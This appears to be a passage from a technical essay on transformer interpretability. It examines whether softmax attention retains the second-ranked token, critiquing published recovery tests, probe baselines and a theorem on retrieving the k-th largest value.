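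The scale of the initial weights matters as well as the seed. If the scaled scores of 64 positions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-weighted position gets about 2% of the weight. With a standard deviation of 3, it gets roughly half. Both networks are untrained, but the second one's states contain far more of the top-weighted token, so the same trained network would look less impressive beside it. In a related result, Heap and colleagues found that on several measures, the versions with redrawn weights came closer to the trained model than the version from before the first training step did. They suspect this is because the redrawn weights had the same overall size as the trained ones.

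A baseline can also randomise only part of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested whether Pythia-160m encodes where places are by fitting linear probes that predict latitude and longitude from the model's states at place names. The baseline was 100 copies of the model that kept the trained embeddings but had random layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while the trained layers ended clearly above the random ones. If the embeddings had been random too, the trained layers would have appeared to add geographic information that was already in the trained embeddings.

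### What a ratio near 1 means

A ratio near 1 means that training didn't change the score, not that the information is absent. If a decoder had an error of 0.05 both before and after training, the ratio would be 1 even though the recovery was excellent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its part-of-speech result. The layers that did no better than the random copies still contain plenty of part-of-speech information, much of which is available from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

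Equal scores can also have different causes. An untrained network's score might come partly from evenly spread attention, which passes on a little of every token, and partly from a guess based on the query. After training, sharper attention might remove the first source while more regular target selection makes the guess more accurate. The score could then stay the same even though the attention output contains less of the second-ranked token. The ratio would look the same if nothing had changed, so separating the sources requires other controls.

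### Controls for other questions

| Control | What changes in the recovery test | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | All weights are random | Did training change the score? |
| Random position | The target is a position drawn at random | Does the state retain the selected token better than an arbitrary one? |
| Shuffled pairs | Each state gets a target token from another pair | How well does a decoder do when the state is irrelevant? |
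| Control task | Each distinct input token gets a fixed random label | How much can the decoder memorise? |
| Query-only decoder | The decoder receives x(t) instead of x′(t) | Can the decoder guess the target without the attention output? |

The random-position control also has a weakness. A token that a head has selected for its content is easier to guess than a random one, so it can be guessed more accurately even if attention passed on no information about either.

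Shuffling the pairs removes any connection between state and target but leaves the targets unchanged. With plenty of data, the decoder can then learn only the best constant guess, so this control measures how much that guess alone lowers the error.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test the decoder's capacity. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the decoder can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Selectivity was negative in Voita and Titov's ELMo experiment, where a decoder did better on random tags than on real ones. The method suits language models, whose tokens recur, but not the real-valued tokens of Yu and colleagues, which practically never occur twice.

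The query-only decoder addresses the guess based on KᵀQ x(t) directly. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Learning to Forget Attention*, used a similar control on GPT-2, though they predicted the attention output and not a selected token. They fitted linear probes that take the state h at a position just before an attention layer and predict the output a that attention will add there. If â is the prediction, their redundancy score is

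R = 1 − |a − â| / |a|

so 1 means perfect prediction. With 10 million tokens of web text, the average was 0.84 for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and 0.92 for the 355-million-parameter version. Middle layers reached 0.97 to 0.99. When they trained GPT-2 from scratch, the score rose from 0.52 at step 10,000 to 0.72 at step 300,000. By then the probes could predict more of what attention adds without seeing any other position.

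The paper's figure of 0.88 is a mean score, the average of 0.84 and 0.92. It doesn't support the headline claim that 88% of attention operations retrieve information that the state already predicts, because a mean score isn't a proportion of operations. Shihab and colleagues found that 34% of individual heads scored above 0.8 and 25% scored below 0.5.

A probe can also score well on this formula by making the same guess every time. If every attention output were the same long vector plus a varying part a tenth as long, a probe that always output the long vector, whatever the state, would score about 0.9. A head that sends most of its weight to the same uninformative token every time would produce outputs much like these. Subtracting the average output first, or reporting the score of the best constant guess alongside R, would show how much of the 0.84 comes from the state.

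Even a perfect score would not make attention superfluous in most layers, because from the second layer on, h already contains whatever earlier attention layers brought in from other positions, and a probe on h can use that information. But in the first layer of a network without positional encoding, such as those in the recovery tests, x(t) encodes only the query's own token, so any improvement from adding the attention output to the decoder's input has to come from attention.

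## What did the recovery tests on the top and second-ranked positions find?

In the networks that Yu and colleagues tested, training made the top-weighted token much easier to recover and left the second-ranked token about as hard to recover as before. With six heads per layer, the error for the top-weighted token fell from 0.32–0.49 to about 0.03. For the second-ranked token, the average error over 41 heads was 0.41 both before and after training.

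An error of 0.41 is close to what a decoder could reach by guessing from the query, so the trained states may hold almost nothing about the second-ranked token that a linear decoder can read. The tests don't establish Yu and colleagues' stronger conclusion that attention concentrates "exclusively" on the top position.

### The networks and their task

All the networks have two layers and take 64 tokens as input. Networks with five heads in the first layer have states with 40 coordinates, those with six heads have 36, and those with seven have 42.

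The networks learned what Yu and colleagues call a generalised D-retrieval target, with D = 6. In earlier work from the same group, Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, defined this family of tasks as

zᵢ = minimum of fᵢ(x(t)) over the positions t in Sᵢ

target = F₀(z₁, …, z_D)

where each set Sᵢ contains at least a quarter of the positions. A simple example is to add the largest and the smallest number in a list. The network must find two extreme values, so D is 2. Yu and colleagues call D the intrinsic dimension of the task.

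The appendix on the recovery tests doesn't specify the functions. Its state sizes follow the rule from another experiment in *InfoFlow*, where the target is

F = Σᵢ max over s and t of x(s)ᵀAᵢx(t)

and A₁ to A_D are fixed random matrices. If the recovery tests used this target too, the natural solution takes two steps. In the first layer, head i finds for each position t the partner s with the highest x(s)ᵀAᵢx(t). The second layer then picks the best t.

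With either target, the correct output depends only on the top-ranked tokens, so changing a second-ranked token doesn't change the output as long as the new token still ranks second. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the network for retaining the second-ranked token.

### Recovery of the top-weighted token

Yu and colleagues print results for three configurations:

| Heads in layers 1 and 2 | Seed | Untrained error | Trained error | Trained-to-untrained ratio |
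|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 12 | 0.32–0.49 | 0.030–0.032 | 0.07–0.10 |
| 5 and 5 | 9 | 0.31–0.38 | 0.17–0.24 | 0.47–0.76 |
| 5 and 6 | 8 | 0.32–0.34 | 0.12–0.25 | 0.34–0.78 |

In the network with six heads in each layer, every head ends with an error of about 0.03, including the fifth, which started with the highest error. Random starting weights can't explain a drop that large, because the errors before training differ from each other far less than they differ from 0.03.

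With five heads in the first layer, the improvement is smaller and uneven. In the network with five and six heads, three heads end between 0.12 and 0.14, while the other two end at 0.21 and 0.25. A likely explanation is that five heads have to find six winners, so at least one head must cover two and can't match either cleanly. A shortage of coordinates is not the reason, because these states are wider than those in the six-head network.

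This fits the theory of head counts that Yu and colleagues developed in 2025. They proved that a one-layer transformer with at least D heads can approximate such a target efficiently, whereas with s < D heads the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as 1/ε^k for an accuracy of ε, where

k = (T/4 − s − D + 1) / ((n + 1)s + 1) − 1

T is the number of tokens and n is the number of coordinates per head. For 64 tokens, five heads, D = 6 and n = 8, k is about −0.87, so the theorem sets no useful limit. With those head sizes, k is positive only above 224 tokens. The recovery tests also use two layers. The difference between five and six heads is therefore an experimental finding that agrees with the theory but doesn't follow from the theorem at this size.

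A network can also still answer accurately with a poorer copy of the winning token. On the target with six matrices, Yu and colleagues report an average task error (NMSE) of 0.0020 for networks with six heads in each layer and 0.0063 for networks with five heads in the first layer and six in the second. The second error is about three times as large, but those networks still explain more than 99% of the variance in the target. The networks in this comparison had a narrower feed-forward block (96 units) than those in the recovery tests. If the result carries over, a network can do the task well even when a linear decoder recovers the winners only roughly from its first-layer states.

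### Recovery of the second-ranked token

For the second-ranked token, Yu and colleagues print seven configurations with 41 first-layer heads in total:

| Heads in layers 1 and 2 | Seed | Untrained error | Trained error | Trained-to-untrained ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 12 | 0.38–0.53 | 0.41–0.42 | 0.78–1.09 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0.37–0.44 | 0.41 | 0.93–1.09 |
| 5 and 6 | 8 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.40–0.41 | 1.02–1.06 |
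| 5 and 7 | 15 | 0.39–0.41 | 0.40–0.41 | 1.00–1.05 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.90–1.06 |
| 7 and 5 | 13 | 0.38–0.41 | 0.40–0.41 | 0.98–1.05 |
| 7 and 7 | 10 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.39–0.41 | 0.86–1.09 |

The ratio is above 1 for 27 heads and below 1 for 14. In the network with five and six heads, all five errors rose, by 5% on average.

The two lowest ratios, 0.78 for head 5 of the six-head network and 0.86 for another head, are low because those heads had unusually high untrained errors. The head with the 0.86 ratio had an untrained error of 0.47, the second highest of all 41, and its error after training was a typical 0.406. If each head's trained error were divided by the average untrained error, 0.406, the two ratios would be 1.02 and 1.00.

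The four heads with the highest untrained errors have the four lowest ratios, in matching order from the highest error and lowest ratio. Across all 41 heads, the standard deviation is 0.029 for the untrained errors and 0.006 for the trained ones.

Training pulls the errors in recovering the second-ranked token, which were spread between 0.37 and 0.53, into a narrow band around 0.41. Five-head networks end in the same band as the others, so although they recover the top-weighted token much less well, they don't recover the second-ranked one any better.

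### How far a guess from the query goes

The band around 0.41 may have a simple explanation, which can be checked with a calculation that isn't in *InfoFlow*. The calculation assumes that each token has four independent standard normal coordinates, as in the experiment with the six matrices, and that a head's scores depend linearly on the tokens it ranks.

Suppose a decoder knows the direction KᵀQx(t), along which the head at position t scores the other tokens. Let u be the unit vector in that direction. Each token has a coordinate z along u and three coordinates at right angles to it. The head ranks tokens by z alone, so the query gives the decoder no information about the other three coordinates. Among 64 tokens, the highest z averages 2.34 and the second-highest 1.96.

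The best the decoder can do is to guess a vector c·u, with the same c every time. Its normalised error is

E = average of [(z − c)² + w²] / (z² + w²)

where w² is the sum of the squares of the other three coordinates. For the top-weighted token, the best c is about 2.23 and the error is 0.34. For the second-ranked token, c is about 1.90 and the error is 0.40. Nearly all of both errors comes from the three unpredictable coordinates.

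These figures are close to the untrained measurements. Across the 16 heads in the three configurations that appear in both tables, the average untrained error is 0.35 for the top-weighted token and 0.41 for the second-ranked one. The measured difference between the two averages 0.058, the same as the calculated difference.

A linear decoder that receives only x(t) would have larger errors than most of these, though, because its guess gets longer as the query token gets longer, while the ideal guess always has the same length. In the best case, where KᵀQ stretches all directions equally, its errors would be 0.42 for the top-weighted token and 0.47 for the second-ranked token, and otherwise they would be higher. Only one of the 16 untrained errors for the top-weighted token and two of the 41 for the second-ranked token are above these values, so the decoders must get some information from elsewhere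 in the state.

This result has several possible explanations. The embedding that turns tokens into states may be nonlinear, which would let a linear decoder approximate the direction of x(t) separately from its length. Bias terms could make a head's direction nearly independent of the query, so that a constant guess would work. The attention output may also contribute, either because it points roughly along u or because it contains some of the selected token.

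In a trained network, the top-weighted token also helps to predict the second-ranked one, because the state retains the top-weighted token well and the two tokens' vectors point in similar directions. The trained network's error of 0.41 for the second-ranked token could therefore be reached without any information from that token.

The calculation therefore suggests that the ratio is near 1 because the decoder guesses similarly in both networks, not because both retain the same modest amount of information about the second-ranked token.

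The query-only decoder described earlier would help settle this. It should receive the embedded state at t, before attention, so that it has the same nonlinear features as the full decoder. For the trained network, a second control should receive that state and the top-weighted tokens of all the heads. If the second control reached an error of 0.41, the attention output would have added nothing about the second-ranked token that a linear decoder could recover. If its error stayed near 0.47, the difference would have to come from something else in the state.

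### Does attention concentrate "exclusively" on the top position?

Yu and colleagues don't report the attention weights in these networks, and the recovery errors constrain them only loosely. If a head always gave its top three positions weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, as in the first example, a linear decoder would recover the top-weighted token with an error of about 0.04, under the same assumptions about tokens and ignoring the other heads. With weights of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the error would be about 0.02. The measured error of 0.03 is between these two, so it is compatible with a head that gives more than a quarter of its weight to other positions.

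If the remaining weight were spread evenly over the other 63 positions, their contributions would largely cancel. The top position would then need only about a third of the weight for an error of 0.03.

Real weights vary from one query to the next, so the same average error could come from a head that puts nearly all its weight on one position for most queries but splits it whenever the two highest scores are close.

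The test on the second-ranked token is not sensitive enough to rule out sharing either. In the example with weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the second-ranked position gets a fifth of the weight, but the error in recovering its token would fall only from about 0.40 to about 0.38, because the top-weighted token enters the same sum with more than three times the weight and obscures most of the signal. That drop of 0.02 is smaller than the spread of errors across the trained layers, which range from 0.387 to 0.419.

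The data therefore support a weaker conclusion, that the trained state contains a good linear copy of the top-weighted token and no comparable copy of the second-ranked token. To test the stronger conclusion, Yu and colleagues would only need to report the average weight on the top position, on the second and on all the rest, and how much these weights vary across queries. The trained networks already compute the weights, and Yu and colleagues did inspect them in their separate experiment on summing three fixed positions.

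#### A task that needs the runner-up

Even if the weights turned out to be very sharp, the task could be the reason. A network that must find six maxima does best when it retrieves each one without mixing in other tokens, and any weight on the second-ranked token adds noise. The result can't show whether training would also discard the second-ranked token when the answer depends on it.

One way to find out is to change only the target. For example, the network could be trained to output the gap between the highest and second-highest values of x(s)ᵀAᵢx(t) for each matrix Aᵢ. If the second-ranked token remained unrecoverable and the task error stayed high, that would point to a limit of attention. If its recovery improved, the current result would mostly reflect what the task rewards. Extra heads would complicate the interpretation, since a network might learn to make one head's top-weighted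 position another head's runner-up. *InfoFlow* also contains a theorem about the resources needed to retrieve lower-ranked values, which is separate evidence from these measurements.

The size of the state also limits what these networks can retain. If tokens have four coordinates, linear copies of a position's own token and the top-weighted tokens of six heads take 28 of the state's 36 coordinates. Adding the six second-ranked tokens would bring the total to 52. With five heads, the total would be 44 out of 40, and with seven it would be 60 out of 42. Some tokens would overlap, so the real requirement is a little lower, but these networks would generally not have room for exact linear copies of both tokens for every head, even if training rewarded it. Repeating the test with wider states would remove this constraint.

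#### What a linear decoder can miss

The state could also hold the second-ranked token in nonlinear form. A two-layer decoder as wide as the feed-forward block could test for this, but its score would need the same controls. A nonlinear decoder can estimate the direction of u from x(t) regardless of its length, so its score could approach 0.40 from that estimate alone. Its error would be evidence that the state retains more only if it were clearly below that of an equally powerful decoder given x(t) and the top-weighted tokens.

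Two trained heads, both in the network with seven heads in each layer, have errors of 0.387 and 0.390, which are slightly below 0.40 by more than a rounding difference. This network has one more head than there are maxima to find, so the decoder may sometimes recover one head's second-ranked token from another head's output. A decoder fitted to a single head's output could not do this. The differences are small enough that they may also be chance.

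### Seeds and missing tables

Yu and colleagues don't say how many seeds they chose the best network from in the recovery tests, but the printed seed labels all lie between 0 and 15, and their experiment with the matrices used 16 runs per configuration. The best network is presumably the one that finds the top-weighted token most reliably, so its recovery error for that token may be lower than a typical network's. It is unclear whether choosing the best network raises or lowers the error for the second-ranked token. Results for every seed would show how the choice affected both errors.

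The different seed labels for the configuration with five heads in each layer (9 and 0) imply that the two tests used different networks, but the untrained errors suggest otherwise:

| Head | Top-weighted token | Second-ranked token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.425 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.311 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.384 | 0.439 | 0.055 |

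The heads have the same order in both columns, and the differences are nearly constant. Configurations with the same seed listed for both tests show the same pattern. Two unrelated sets of random heads would match in order by chance only 1 time in 120. One of the seed labels is therefore probably wrong, in which case both results come from the same network. Yu and colleagues could confirm this by checking which saved network they used.

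The tables for the top-weighted token are also incomplete. According to the text, the test covered six configurations, but only three have tables. The text gives a range of 0.08 to 0.84 for the ratios, while those in the tables range from 0.065 to 0.78. The 0.84 must come from a configuration without a table.

The missing tables matter for the claim that recovery improves most when the first layer has at least six heads. Among the networks that meet this condition, only the one with six heads in each layer has printed results on the top-weighted token. All the errors of about 0.03 come from that network. Tables for the networks with seven heads in the first layer, and for the one with six in the first layer and five in the second, would show whether the large improvement is typical.

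No one seems to have published a replication yet. The closest later work is *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026), which measured how many positions nine trained language models use, rather than what can be recovered, as Yu and colleagues did. At every layer, head and query, Mudarisov and colleagues kept the N positions with the highest attention weights and set the other weights to zero. They increased N until the model's prediction loss came within a chosen distance of its normal value. As a control, they kept N randomly chosen positions.

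The same intervention would suit the small networks in *InfoFlow*. One could keep only the top-weighted position in every first-layer head, measure the task error, and then add the second-ranked position. If the error with one position matched that of the full network, the network would not depend on the second-ranked position, even if a decoder could read information about it from the state.

The effect of deleting attention weights depends on whether the remaining weights are rescaled. If the top position has 70% of a head's weight, deleting the rest also shrinks the head's output, which alone could raise the task error. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum prevents this. Mudarisov and colleagues tested deletion with and without this rescaling and found that rescaling can substantially reduce the number of positions a model needs. A follow-up on the *InfoFlow* networks should therefore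 report both results and cover several seeds.

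## Does softmax itself prevent recovery of lower-ranked positions?

Softmax doesn't rule out recovery of lower-ranked positions, but it makes the largest of many values easy to retrieve and the second-largest hard. Yu and colleagues prove that a single narrow head needs an enormous decoder if the answer has to be precise for every possible input. At the precision of their recovery tests, however, the theorem sets no useful limit, and wider or additional heads weaken it further.

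### The theorem on the k-th largest value

The input is a list of T numbers between 0 and 1. A small network f₁ turns each number into a vector with n coordinates, and the head averages these vectors with softmax weights. A second small network f₂, the decoder, turns the average into one number:

output = f₂( Σₜ exp(ρ(x(t))) · f₁(x(t)) / Σₜ exp(ρ(x(t))) )

The function ρ gives each number its attention score. It never falls as the number rises, so the largest number also has the highest score. Suppose the output is within ε of the k-th largest number for every input, and k is at least 2. Then f₁ and f₂ together need at least on the order of

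ε^−((T−k)/(n+1) − 1)

parameters. The exponent grows in proportion to T, which is why Yu and colleagues describe the cost as exponential in the length of the input.

With T = 64 numbers, k = 2 and n = 6 (the width of each head in the six-head network from the recovery tests), the exponent is about 7.9, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 230. The proof has T − k + 1 in place of T − k, which raises the factor to 256. The informal version of the theorem has T − k − 1, which lowers it to 210.

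The exponent shrinks as k grows, so the theorem doesn't imply that lower ranks are harder to retrieve. In this example, it sets no limit for the 57th-largest number or any number ranked below it.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs two inputs that the head can hardly tell apart although their k-th largest numbers differ. With 64 numbers, k = 2, n = 6 and ε = 0.00001, it runs as follows:

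1. Fix the top k − 1 numbers at 1. Here that is one number, which leaves 63 free. The second-largest number in the input is then the largest free one.
2. Give each free number its own narrow range below 0.5, with 99 possible values spaced 0.00004 apart. This grid contains 99⁶³ candidate inputs, or about 5 × 10¹²⁵.
3. For each candidate, record the six weighted sums that the free numbers contribute (one per coordinate) and their total weight. The attention output depends on the free numbers only through these seven quantities.
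4. Divide the space of possible records into cells with sides of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. There are about 16,000 times more candidates than cells, so by the pigeonhole principle two different candidates must share a cell.
5. Set every free number on which these two candidates agree to 0. This changes both records by the same amount, so they still nearly coincide. The largest free number is now one on which the candidates differ, so their second-largest numbers are at least 0.00004 apart.
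6. Compare the attention outputs. They differ by less than 10⁻¹⁵ in each coordinate, but the decoder's answers must differ by at least 0.00002 if each is within 0.00001 of the truth.

The decoder therefore needs a slope of about 15 billion. The theorem limits the decoder's weights to 1 in magnitude, so each hidden unit can add at most √6, or about 2.4, to the slope. Reaching that slope takes at least about 6 billion hidden units.

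The two attention outputs are close but not necessarily identical. The proof shows that a decoder would have to be extremely sensitive to small differences in its input to use information about the second-largest number, but it doesn't show that this information is absent.

### Why the top position escapes

The number fixed at 1 in step 1 occupies first place and also keeps the total weight from becoming small, because it has the largest possible weight. Softmax divides by that total, so a small total could magnify a tiny difference between two records into a large difference between outputs. The argument fails for k = 1 because there is no such number.

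A simple construction shows that a small decoder is enough to recover the largest number closely. The score is βx, and the head averages the numbers. With T numbers, the average falls short of the maximum by at most log(T)/β, because the shortfall can't exceed the entropy of the weights divided by β. *Learning Decision-Stump Thresholds in Context* (2026) proves a lemma of this kind. With 64 numbers, a β of 416 guarantees an error below about 0.01, and a larger β reduces the error further without adding units to the decoder. The theorem allows this construction because it places no limit on how steep ρ can be.

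If the candidates can't be arbitrarily close to each other, a much smaller β is enough. *Three Tokens Force Exponential Feature Rank in Nonnegative Kernel Attention* (2026) considers a head that must find the smallest overlap between the query's 0-or-1 vector and any vector in a list of them. Overlaps are whole numbers, so the smallest is at least 1 below every larger one. The paper proves that a score scale β of log(n/ε) is enough for lists of up to n vectors. For 64 vectors and an error ε of 0.01, that is 8.8.

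Raising β, the steepness of the softmax, isolates the largest number by removing all the others from the average, including the second-largest. Lowering β brings the second-largest back, but mixed with the other numbers.

### How precise the answer must be before the bound matters

The statement of the theorem leaves out a constant factor, which the proof makes it possible to calculate. For 64 numbers, k = 2 and n = 6, the minimum size of the decoder is:

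| Allowed error ε | Grid values per free number | Minimum hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 4 | below 1 |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 26 |
| 0.00005 | 19 | about 10,700 |
| 0.00001 | 99 | about 6 billion |

The feed-forward blocks in the recovery tests have 384 hidden units. The bound would rule out a decoder of that size only if the error had to be below about 0.00008 on numbers between 0 and 1. A sharper proof might improve the constant, but the current theorem applies to a level of precision far beyond what the recovery tests achieved. Even their best reconstructions of the top-weighted token typically miss by about a sixth of its length.

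Several of the theorem's other assumptions also limit what it can explain:

- *One head.* The same counting argument extends to H heads if all of them give higher scores to higher numbers, a calculation that isn't in *InfoFlow*. The exponent becomes (T − k + 1)/(H(n + 1)) − 1. With six heads it falls from 8 to 0.5, so halving ε multiplies the bound by only 1.4.
- *Scalar tokens.* With vectors, different heads can rank the same tokens along different directions, so one head's runner-up may be another head's winner. The theorem also assumes that tokens can take any value in a range, and a finite vocabulary changes the count.
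- *Scores that rise with value.* Yu and colleagues add this condition so that the wanted number can't simply be the maximum of some other scoring function. A head whose scores fall with value would retrieve the smallest number, which is the 64th-largest, as easily as the other head retrieves the largest.
- *Bounded weights.* If the decoder's weights could be as large as 100, the minimum number of hidden units would drop by a factor of 10,000.

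The bound also depends on the width of the head. Vaswani and colleagues used 64 coordinates per head. At that width, the bound disappears at 64 tokens, but at 1,000 tokens the exponent is about 14.

### Worst-case bounds and average errors

The theorem requires a small error on every input, whereas the recovery tests average over random inputs, and the worst-case and average errors can differ greatly. If the 64 numbers are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the second-largest averages 0.969 with a standard deviation of 0.021. A decoder that ignores the attention output and always returns 0.969 is typically off by about 0.02, and its normalised recovery error is below 0.001. But its worst-case error is 0.969, because all the numbers could be 0.

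The two inputs in the proof are also very unusual. Each contains a 1, and its other numbers are all either 0 or within a narrow range below 0.5. A network could fail on every such input without visibly changing its average error.

Another theorem in *InfoFlow* also distinguishes average error from worst-case error. In it, one network compresses m numbers into n coordinates and a second network restores them. Yu and colleagues show how to make the average error small with on the order of ε^−(m/n) parameters. The first network cuts each number into binary digits and packs the digits of several numbers into one coordinate. This requires sudden jumps, which smooth units can approximate everywhere except in narrow bands around each jump. Inputs in those bands may be restored very inaccurately, but they are rare enough to have little effect on the average. The theorem's lower bound, like the one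 for the k-th largest number, applies only to the worst case.

The theorem limits nonlinear decoders, but the recovery tests used linear ones, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the theorem. The theorem also applies to any weights within its limits, trained or random, so it can't explain why training improved recovery of one token but barely changed recovery of the other.

Yu and colleagues describe the recovery tests as "empirical confirmation" that softmax attention concentrates on the top position. The tests are compatible with the theorem, but they would probably have given similar results if the theorem were false, since the task doesn't reward keeping the second-ranked token. A better test would vary the length of the input and the width of the heads. With eight tokens and heads of width 8, for example, the theorem sets no limit. If recovery of the second-ranked token still didn't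 improve with training, something other than the theorem's limit would have to be the cause.

### How several positions can get through

#### Positional encoding

In Yu and colleagues' experiment on summing the first three tokens, softmax gave three positions equal weight. A learned positional encoding gave the head each token's position. After training on 50,000 examples, the network had almost no error on new inputs.

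The head kept only the sum of the tokens, though. Averaging reduces the three tokens' six coordinates to two, and swapping the first two tokens leaves the average unchanged. A linear decoder reading this average can explain only a third of the variance in any one token. The positional encoding doesn't help separate the tokens, because it adds the same amount to the average whatever they are.

A wider head can keep the tokens apart. In their earlier paper on head counts, Yu and colleagues describe an encoder that uses the position to place each token in its own block of coordinates, with zeros everywhere else. If the head then gives all T positions equal weight, its output is

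(1/T) · (x(1), x(2), …, x(T))

and a linear decoder can recover every token by multiplying by T. For 64 tokens with four coordinates each, the head needs 256 coordinates. Softmax is at its least selective here, yet nothing is lost, so the averaging itself isn't what destroys the tokens. They become inseparable when their values overlap in too few coordinates. Yu and colleagues consider the construction impractical, since the width has to grow with the length of the input.

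#### Sparse averaging

The relevant positions can also vary from input to input. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) defines a task called q-sparse averaging. Each position holds a vector and a list of q positions, and its correct output is the average of the vectors at the listed positions. A single attention unit can compute these averages to within an error of about 1/q, but the embedding dimension it needs grows linearly with q.

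*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) studies a simpler version with one list per input and normally distributed tokens. It proves that transformers can learn sparse averaging through training, without hand-picked weights.

In both tasks the selected positions are tied for the highest weight, and all the others get little or no weight. The results therefore show that attention can retrieve from several positions at once, but not that it can retrieve a position ranked below another. The average is again a combination of tokens. With q equal weights, a linear decoder can attribute only a 1/q share of the variance to each token, unless the values keep the tokens in separate coordinates.

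#### More heads and more layers

Extra heads are more efficient when a task needs several separate tokens. In Yu and colleagues' theorem on head counts, the D heads that retrieve D different extremes need only two coordinates each, and the number of parameters grows with 1/ε at a rate that doesn't depend on T.

They tested this with one-layer networks that had to sum four maxima, each along a different direction. With fewer than four heads, the error increased as the input grew from 8 to 128 tokens. With four heads, it was around 10⁻⁶. In a text-retrieval task based on MS MARCO, longer inputs lowered accuracy only when the network had fewer than about 12 heads. For CIFAR-10 images, the threshold was about ten heads. Adding heads also made the states wider in the text and image experiments, so width may account for part of the effect. A synthetic experiment that kept the total width close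 to 32 showed similar trends.

An extra head helps recover a lower-ranked token only if it ranks the tokens differently. When the tokens are single numbers and every head gives higher scores to higher numbers, all the heads give the most weight to the same token.

Adding layers is another way to compare more tokens. In one *InfoFlow* task, the network has to find the smallest value of 2(1 + x(s) · x(t)) over all pairs of positions. With 64 tokens and one head with six coordinates, a single layer needs at least on the order of ε^−6.75 parameters. Two layers, each with one such head, need at most on the order of 1/ε parameters in total, because they can split the search for the best pair into two steps.

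A two-layer network could find the second-largest value. The first layer would copy the largest value to every position, the feed-forward block would lower the score of the position that holds it, and the second layer would pick the largest of the rest. If the top two values were nearly equal, the feed-forward block might suppress both, so the method would work on most inputs but not in the worst case.

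### Training sharpens attention, and longer inputs spread it

The theorem on the k-th largest number limits what a head can do, whatever its weights. Two other lines of work address how sharp attention actually becomes, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) analyse a simplified head whose output is a single number, the weighted average of v · x(t) over all tokens. Each training input has a label Y of 1 or −1, and the loss falls as Y times the output rises. If v is fixed, each token has a fixed usefulness, Y · (v · x(t)). Moving weight from a less useful token to the most useful one always lowers the loss, however sharp the attention already is, so gradient descent can always lower the loss further by making the scores more extreme.

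Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that the attention parameters p then grow without limit, provided that all the less useful tokens in an input are equally useful. With a single training input, the direction of p also converges to the solution of

minimise |p| subject to p · (k(best) − k(t)) ≥ 1 for every other token t

where k(t) is the key of token t. This is the max-margin problem from support vector machines, a classic method for separating two groups of points. As p grows in this direction, the weight on the best token approaches 1. With several training inputs and arbitrary token scores, gradient descent may settle on a token that is more useful only than its closest competitors.

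Spreading attention over several positions can be optimal even when only one token matters. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, study tasks in which the answer depends on one token at an unknown position, and the tokens give only probabilistic clues about which one it is. A softmax head can reach the lowest possible error on these tasks, but linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a linear function, cannot. The best head weights each position by the probability that it is the relevant one, so lower-ranked positions keep some weight because any of them might be relevant.

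Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *softmax is not enough (for sharp out-of-distribution)*, keep the network fixed and lengthen the input instead. If the gap between the highest and lowest scaled scores never exceeds δ, every attention weight among n positions lies between e^−δ/n and e^δ/n. For a fixed δ, even the largest attention weight must shrink towards zero as n grows. They prove that such a δ exists for any transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers. They also show that this bound is proportional to the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, so a network can sharpen its attention only through larger weights in those matrices or larger token states.

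The two results are compatible because they take different limits. At a fixed length, further training can keep sharpening a head's attention as long as this lowers the loss. Once training stops, δ has an upper bound, and any head's attention will spread out on a long enough input.

Veličković and colleagues saw this in a network trained to report a feature of the highest-valued item in sets of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp at those sizes but spread out as the sets grew, and its accuracy fell to 81.3% with 256 items. Lowering the softmax temperature whenever attention was too spread out helped only a little. With that correction, accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 82.1% with 256 and 14.0% with 16,384.

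The spreading of weight is only part of the problem. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) repeated the experiment and reported 17.6% accuracy with 4,096 items. Putting all the weight on the highest-scoring item raised this only to 36.3%, so the network must often have given the wrong item the highest score. The paper's layer, which replaces softmax by counting how many other items have a higher priority than each item, was right at least 99.95% of the time on sets of up to 16,384 items.

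### Why spread weight is not readable content

When attention spreads, the lower-ranked positions gain weight, but their tokens don't become easier to recover. A head that gives 99% of its weight to one of 64 positions and splits the rest evenly has a score gap of 8.7 between the top position and each of the others. The table shows how much of the variance in a position's value a linear decoder can explain as the input gets longer and the gap stays fixed, assuming that the values are independent, vary equally and don't affect the weights.

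| Positions | Weight on the top position | Combined weight on the others | R² for the top value | R² for any other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99% | 1% | 0.999998 | 0.00000003 |
| 1,024 | 86% | 14% | 0.99997 | 0.00000003 |
| 16,384 | 28% | 72% | 0.9996 | 0.00000003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.975 | 0.00000003 |

The combined weight on the lower-ranked positions rises from 1% to over 99%, but each of them is no easier to recover. Each one still contributes very little compared with the top position, and the longer input only adds more values to the same sum. Even with equal weights, a linear decoder could explain only one millionth of the variance in each value.

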